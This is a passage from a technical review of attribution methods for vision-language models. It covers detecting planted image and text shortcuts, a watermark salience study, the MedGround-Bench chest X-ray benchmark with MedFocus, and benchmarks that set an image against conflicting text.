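To detect these cases, they treated each prediction as a point whose coordinates are the image effect, the text effect and the interaction. The farther a point is from its 25th-nearest neighbor in a reference group, the more unusual the prediction. The AUROC, here the probability that a marker case scores as more unusual than an ordinary one, was 0.987 for the digits and 1.000 for the X-rays. InterSHAP did practically as well (0.985 and 1.000) without CMA's slow search for edits. MM-SHAP did worse than chance (0.438 and 0.360).

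In practice, someone has to set a threshold for how unusual a prediction must be before a person reviews it. At a threshold of 10%, CMA flagged every case with a marker in the image but only 73.8% of those with the line of text, and it raised no false alarms. At 20%, it flagged 81.0% of the text cases, but it also flagged 4.4% of the ordinary digits and 6.7% of the ordinary X-rays.

These rates come from very few inputs, at most 15 per group for digits and 10 for X-rays. Even if the true false alarm rate were 26%, a test on 10 X-rays would produce no false alarms about 5% of the time.

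The method also works only for rare shortcuts. The reference group of 100 X-rays contained four with the hospital's mark, so the 25th-nearest point to a marked film had to belong to an ordinary one. If 30 of the 100 had the mark, the 25th-nearest point could belong to another marked film, and the prediction would look normal. A hospital whose portable scanner prints a mark on a third of its films would have this problem. Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that common shortcuts may go undetected.

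CMA's main advantage was in finding where the marker was. This table gives the IoU between the planted marker and the part that each method highlighted or edited:

| Method | Corner marker | Hospital's mark | Line of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA | 0.97 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| MultiViz | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| EAGLE | 0.11 | 0.07 | 1.00 |

In one example, removing the corner marker changed the prediction from 0 back to 7, while editing only the text left it at 0. This is convincing evidence that the marker caused the prediction of 0 for that image. But the IoU scores penalise methods that use large regions. If a region contains the whole marker and is ten times as large, its IoU is 0.10 even though the method found the marker. EAGLE's low scores on images may therefore reflect the size of its regions more than a failure to find the marker.

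### Would the marker stand out anyway?

A method could also pass such a test by highlighting anything conspicuous. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested for this with classifiers that told cats from dogs. They added a translucent watermark to the training images in three different ways:

- For one classifier, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, so it was a useful clue.
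- For another, half of the images of each animal had it, so it contained no information.
- For the last, no training image had it.

The first classifier did learn to use the watermark. Its AUROC for telling the animals apart fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both. The second classifier scored 0.89 either way.

Five attribution methods nevertheless gave the watermark extra credit for all three classifiers. Whether the test image had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in how much credit that area received. Whether the watermark had been a clue in training explained at most 3%. The maps looked much like the output of a simple edge-detection filter that uses no model.

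All five methods use gradients or pass credit back through the model's layers. Black-box methods should be less prone to this error, because they credit a part only if changing it changes the output. Still, the study shows that a test with a planted marker needs a control. The investigator should train a second classifier on the same films with the marker placed at random, and check that the attribution no longer favours the marker. Hasić and colleagues compare films with and without the marker, but they don't compare classifiers that use it with classifiers that ignore it. CMA would probably pass this test, since removing a marker that the classifier ignores wouldn't change the prediction.

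Clark and colleagues also set a stricter standard than faithfulness by requiring an important feature to be statistically associated with the correct label. A model's output can depend on a feature without this association. For example, the AUROC of the classifier trained without watermarks fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the test images had a watermark, so the watermark must have affected some predictions. Attributing those predictions to the watermark would be faithful, even though the watermark is unrelated to whether the image shows a cat or a dog.

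### From small classifiers to general models

Each classifier in CMA's tests combined Gemma 3, a pretrained vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, with a small network trained on its final internal state. The classifiers only chose from a fixed list of classes, so the difficulties with rewording, reasoning and earlier words could not arise. Hasić and colleagues also kept only the predictions that followed the planted marker, so each one had a single dominant cause. When a general model reads a film with a clinical note, its answer may have several overlapping causes. CMA's test on a commercial model used such inputs, but nobody knew what had actually caused the model's answers.

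These tests are therefore best treated as a minimum requirement. A method that can't find the only cause of a simple classifier's prediction is unlikely to do better on a harder case, and one that passes may still fail when the film and the note contain the same evidence.

An investigator can't train a marker into a closed model, but a written instruction can create a similar dependence. The investigator might instruct the model to answer "yes" whenever a small white square appears in a corner of the film. The investigator first confirms that adding the square to films of normal hearts changes "no" to "yes", then runs the attribution method and checks that the square ranks first. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite in a similar way, by planting instructions in a text. Since the square has no effect without the instruction, a joint attribution should credit both the square and the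 instruction and show a positive interaction between them. The planted cause is still unusually simple, but the test uses the same model, service and scoring rule as the real investigation.

### MedGround-Bench

Xiong and colleagues looked for ordinary X-ray questions on which they could verify the cause of a model's answer, rather than planting causes. They took 6,170 findings that experts had marked with boxes in three public datasets and turned each into a question of the form "Is there evidence of [attribute] in the image?" For each of six open-weight models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, a question qualified only if the model answered it correctly, changed its answer when RadEdit removed the finding from the experts' boxes, and kept its answer when RadEdit instead edited everything outside the boxes. They ran the last check twice, once telling RadEdit to show no sign of the finding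 and once telling it to show no abnormality at all.

They repeated the process with the models reasoning step by step. The resulting benchmark, MedGround-Bench, has 3,940 samples, 1,880 with direct answers and 2,060 with reasoning. Each sample pairs a question with a model, so the same film can appear several times.

This answer key doesn't depend on any of the attribution methods under test. MedFocus hides regions with black boxes, while the filter uses realistic edits, so MedFocus can't score well just by repeating the measurement that produced the key.

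Only about 5% of the combinations passed all three checks. For Qwen2.5-VL 7B with direct answers, 75.3% of answers were wrong, 22.4% were correct but failed a later check, and 2.3% were "grounded", meaning that they passed all three. At that rate, an investigator would need about 2,200 marked questions to get 50 verified cases.

Accuracy was a poor guide to how many answers would pass. These are the results for direct answers on ImaGenome, one of the three datasets:

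| Model | Correct | Correct and grounded | Grounded share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 84.7% | 3.0% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.5% | 6.9% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 50.5% | 7.5% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 41.4% | 3.9% | 9% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 66.3% | 16.1% | 24% |
| MedGemma 4B | 57.9% | 19.9% | 34% |

Every question asks about a finding that experts marked, so the correct answer seems to always be "yes". A model that says "yes" to almost everything would be correct most of the time and would rarely change its answer when the finding disappears. This could explain the results for Gemma 3 4B. The two MedGemma models, which have medical training, account for 1,035 of the 1,880 direct samples, so averages over the benchmark mostly describe them.

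### How MedFocus selects a region

Before it can hide anything, MedFocus has to locate the heart, lungs and other structures on a new film. It works as follows:

1. It compares the film with 16 normal films from ImaGenome on which all 11 regions are already marked, and picks the closest match as a reference.
2. It matches the two films using optimal transport, a method that treats brightness as a material and finds the cheapest way to move it from one film to the other.
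3. For each region, it takes the smallest area of the new film that receives 75% of the region's brightness and draws a box around it. MedSAM, a model that outlines structures in medical images, then uses the box to draw a cleaner outline.
4. It blacks out a box around each region, and around each of four left-right pairs, and adds up the falls in the log-probability of the original answer.
5. It returns the region or pair with the largest total. If no total is large enough, it returns the whole film.

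The matching in step 2 minimises

$$\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}T_{ij} + \lambda_1 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(T\mathbf{1}\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}}) + \lambda_2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(T^{\top}\mathbf{1}\,\|\,\mu_{\text{new}}),$$

where $T_{ij}$ is the brightness moved from pixel $i$ of the reference to pixel $j$ of the new film, and $C_{ij}$ is the squared distance between them. The vectors $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ and $\mu_{\text{new}}$ describe how brightness is distributed over each film. The two $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ terms penalise a plan whose totals differ from these distributions, but they don't forbid it. This matters because disease changes the brightness of a region. Fluid makes part of a lung white, for instance, and a strict plan would have to bring the extra brightness from neighbouring regions, which would distort the outline.

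Returning the whole film in step 5 is a sensible way to report that no single region mattered, but it can also score fairly well on a benchmark with large boxes.

### Did MedFocus beat a box around the whole film?

The average IoU on direct answers, 37.9% for MedFocus against 20.4% for occlusion (hiding one area at a time), or 25.8% with a tuned cutoff, conceals large differences between datasets:

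| Method | ImaGenome | VinDR-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | 804 | 433 | 643 |
| MedFocus | 54.3 | 14.9 | 33.0 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 7.7 | 22.7 |
| Model names the region, MedSAM outlines it | 37.6 | 8.3 | 21.8 |
| Occlusion | 22.2 | 13.6 | 20.6 |
| RISE | 19.2 | 10.1 | 16.8 |
| Model gives the coordinates of a box | 8.2 | 2.5 | 7.6 |

Gradient-weighted attention, the best of the 11 existing methods on ImaGenome, drew boxes around nearly the whole film. Its average over the three datasets, weighted by the number of samples, is 26.3%. The three methods with tuned cutoffs scored between 25.3% and 26.4%, so even after tuning they did only about as well as a box around almost everything.

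MedFocus is still well ahead of that level on each dataset, so it does find something. But its lead on ImaGenome is partly due to taking its list of regions and its reference films from that dataset, which records findings by the anatomical regions they affect. The experts' boxes there mostly match regions that MedFocus can choose, while the other methods have to build the same shapes from patches. On VinDR-CXR, where the boxes are much smaller, MedFocus beat occlusion by only 1.3 points, and occlusion was more precise (22% of its area was inside the experts' boxes, compared with 16% for MedFocus).

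A rule that always picks both lungs would be a harder control than the whole film, but Xiong and colleagues don't report one. The lungs were part of the marked area in 767 of the 804 ImaGenome samples, and MedFocus included each lung in about three quarters of its answers. MedFocus's lead over occlusion was much smaller for the 35 samples in which the marked area included the heart (45.4% against 39.1%) than for the lungs (55.3% against 24.0%).

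The settings for the other black-box methods may also have worsened their results. RISE used only 64 random masks per film, far too few to measure small effects reliably. Occlusion hid one small patch at a time, which may barely change the answer when a disease covers both lungs. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether MedFocus did better because it uses anatomical regions or because it hides larger areas. Testing occlusion with lung-sized patches would help distinguish these explanations.

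In two of the rows, the models report their own evidence. When asked for coordinates, they gave boxes that hardly overlapped the verified evidence. When they named the region in words and MedSAM outlined it, the result was better, but no better than a box around nearly the whole film.

### What the filter leaves out

The filter's two kinds of edit test whether the boxed area is necessary and whether it is enough without the original background. Only one pattern of dependence passes both tests:

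| What the "yes" depends on | Finding edited out | Background edited | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boxed area alone | no | yes | Yes |
| Either the boxed area or the background | yes | yes | No |
| Both together | no | no | No |
| The background alone | yes | no | No |
| Neither, because the model always says "yes" | yes | yes | No |

The benchmark thus leaves out redundancy and interaction, the two situations in which attribution methods disagree most. In the remaining samples, hiding the boxed area should lower the score and restoring it should raise the score, so leave-one-out effects and Shapley values should identify the same area. Existing methods' poor results are more worrying because these samples are easier, but for the same reason MedFocus's better results are little evidence of how it would perform on harder cases.

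Xiong and colleagues point out that findings spread over several regions remain well represented, because the editor removes all of a finding's boxes at once. Findings that covered more than two regions rose from 27.8% of the original ImaGenome questions to 44.7% of the samples that passed the filter, while findings in a single region fell from 37.1% to 20.3%. A likely reason is that editing a larger area is more likely to change the answer and leaves less background that could change it. The benchmark therefore has larger boxes, so broad attributions score better on it.

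The benchmark also leaves out wrong answers. Xiong and colleagues argue that the right attribution for a wrong answer is ambiguous. Such attributions are also hard to test here, because a wrong answer in this benchmark is a "no" about a finding that is present, and removing the finding would leave the answer at "no". The investigator would need a different edit, such as making the finding more obvious or removing whatever might have distracted the model. Attributions for false alarms, where the model says "yes" about a healthy film, would be easier to check, since the investigator could look for an edit that changes the answer to "no". A doctor who wants to use attributions to catch mistakes needs evidence about both kinds of error.

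Finally, the samples contain no clinical notes, so the benchmark can't test whether a method correctly attributes an answer to text. Adding notes to the same films would reduce the number of samples further. If the note mentions an enlarged heart, the model may still answer "yes" after the editor has reduced the heart to a normal size, in which case the filter would discard the question.

The filter can also discard good cases because of a poor edit, or keep bad ones. An answer passes the second check whether its probability falls from 0.55 to 0.45 or from 0.95 to 0.05. Repeating each edit several times and requiring a minimum drop would make the key more reliable, though even fewer questions would pass.

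### Conflicts between image and text

Conflicting inputs provide a known answer for text as well as images. If the film shows a normal heart and the note says that the heart is enlarged, the model's answer reveals which one it followed, provided that it doesn't simply prefer one answer. *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) deals with this problem by reversing the conflict. For the X-ray, the two versions together separate four kinds of behaviour:

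| Film normal, note says "enlarged" | Film enlarged, note says "normal" | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | followed the note |
| no | yes | followed the film |
| yes | yes | answered "yes" regardless |
| no | no | answered "no" regardless |

The investigator has to run this test on every item, because a model's general preference is a poor guide to a single answer. In *Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs*, LLaVA-v1.6 followed the image in 9.2% of verified conflicts and Qwen2.5-VL in 80.7%.

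The same model can also switch between relying on the text and relying on the image as a task gets harder. Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka, in *Mixed Signals*, built five sets of conflicting images and texts. According to Megagon Labs' *When Vision-language models get conflicting Information, Which Signal Does It Trust?*, the six models they tested, including GPT-4o and o4-mini, relied almost entirely on the equation to find the root of a linear function. For polynomials of degree three or four, they tended to follow the graph. These models are old by now, but the source that newer ones rely on also varies. Ghosh and Gupta (2026), in *Which Source Wins?*, made either the image or the text harder to read. On arithmetic problems, five of six models moved away from degraded text more strongly than from degraded images. On 229 conflicts between charts and reports, all six moved away from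 degraded images more strongly, and so did GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Degrading an input step by step gives a finer test than a fixed conflict. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) varied the quality of each input separately and found that the probability of the text's answer changed along an S-shaped curve. A faithful attribution should change with that probability. Hasić and colleagues ran a related test on CMA, without conflicts, and the image's share fell towards zero as they erased the image. Once the original and edited images are both blank, CMA's formula gives the image a share of zero whatever the model does, so only the intermediate steps are informative.

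Amara, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Why context matters in VQA and Reasoning*, show how a conflict between image and text can expose a bad attribution. They wrote 100 yes/no questions that people could answer only from the image, then added misleading text. The LLaVA models' accuracy fell to about what it was without an image, so the text clearly had a large influence. Yet the image still received more attention than the text. Telling the model to focus on the text changed its accuracy but not how it divided its attention. Amara and colleagues summed attention over all the tokens of each input, and an image usually has far more tokens than a short text, which may explain part of the result. A black-box method could be tested on the same 100 questions, and it should give the misleading text substantial credit whenever adding the text changed the answer.

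Some filters keep only the clearest cases, as MedGround-Bench does. *MoGround* (2026) has a model answer each candidate question from the image, from the text and from both. It keeps the question only if the three answers fit the pattern expected when only one input contains the evidence. This gives a clean answer key for "image" or "text", but again none for redundant or combined evidence.

A conflict can also include the language prior. In *VTK-Bench* (Lu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the image, the text and common knowledge each support a different answer. Suppose a photo shows a drone with eight propellers, the text gives the number as six, and most drones have four. Answering "eight" then suggests the model relied on the photo, "six" on the text and "four" on the prior. To check that the model has this prior, the researchers also ask the question without the photo or the text. In most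 of the 11 open-weight models tested on 300 items, mistakes matched the prior more often than the text. Larger models followed misleading text much less often than smaller ones, but their reliance on the prior fell less.

The answer "four" is a useful test for measures that divide credit between the inputs. Both the photo and the text contradict it, so restoring either one should lower its probability or leave it unchanged. Signed effects would show this as negative or zero values. Percentage shares would still divide 100% of the credit between the two inputs, although neither supports the answer.
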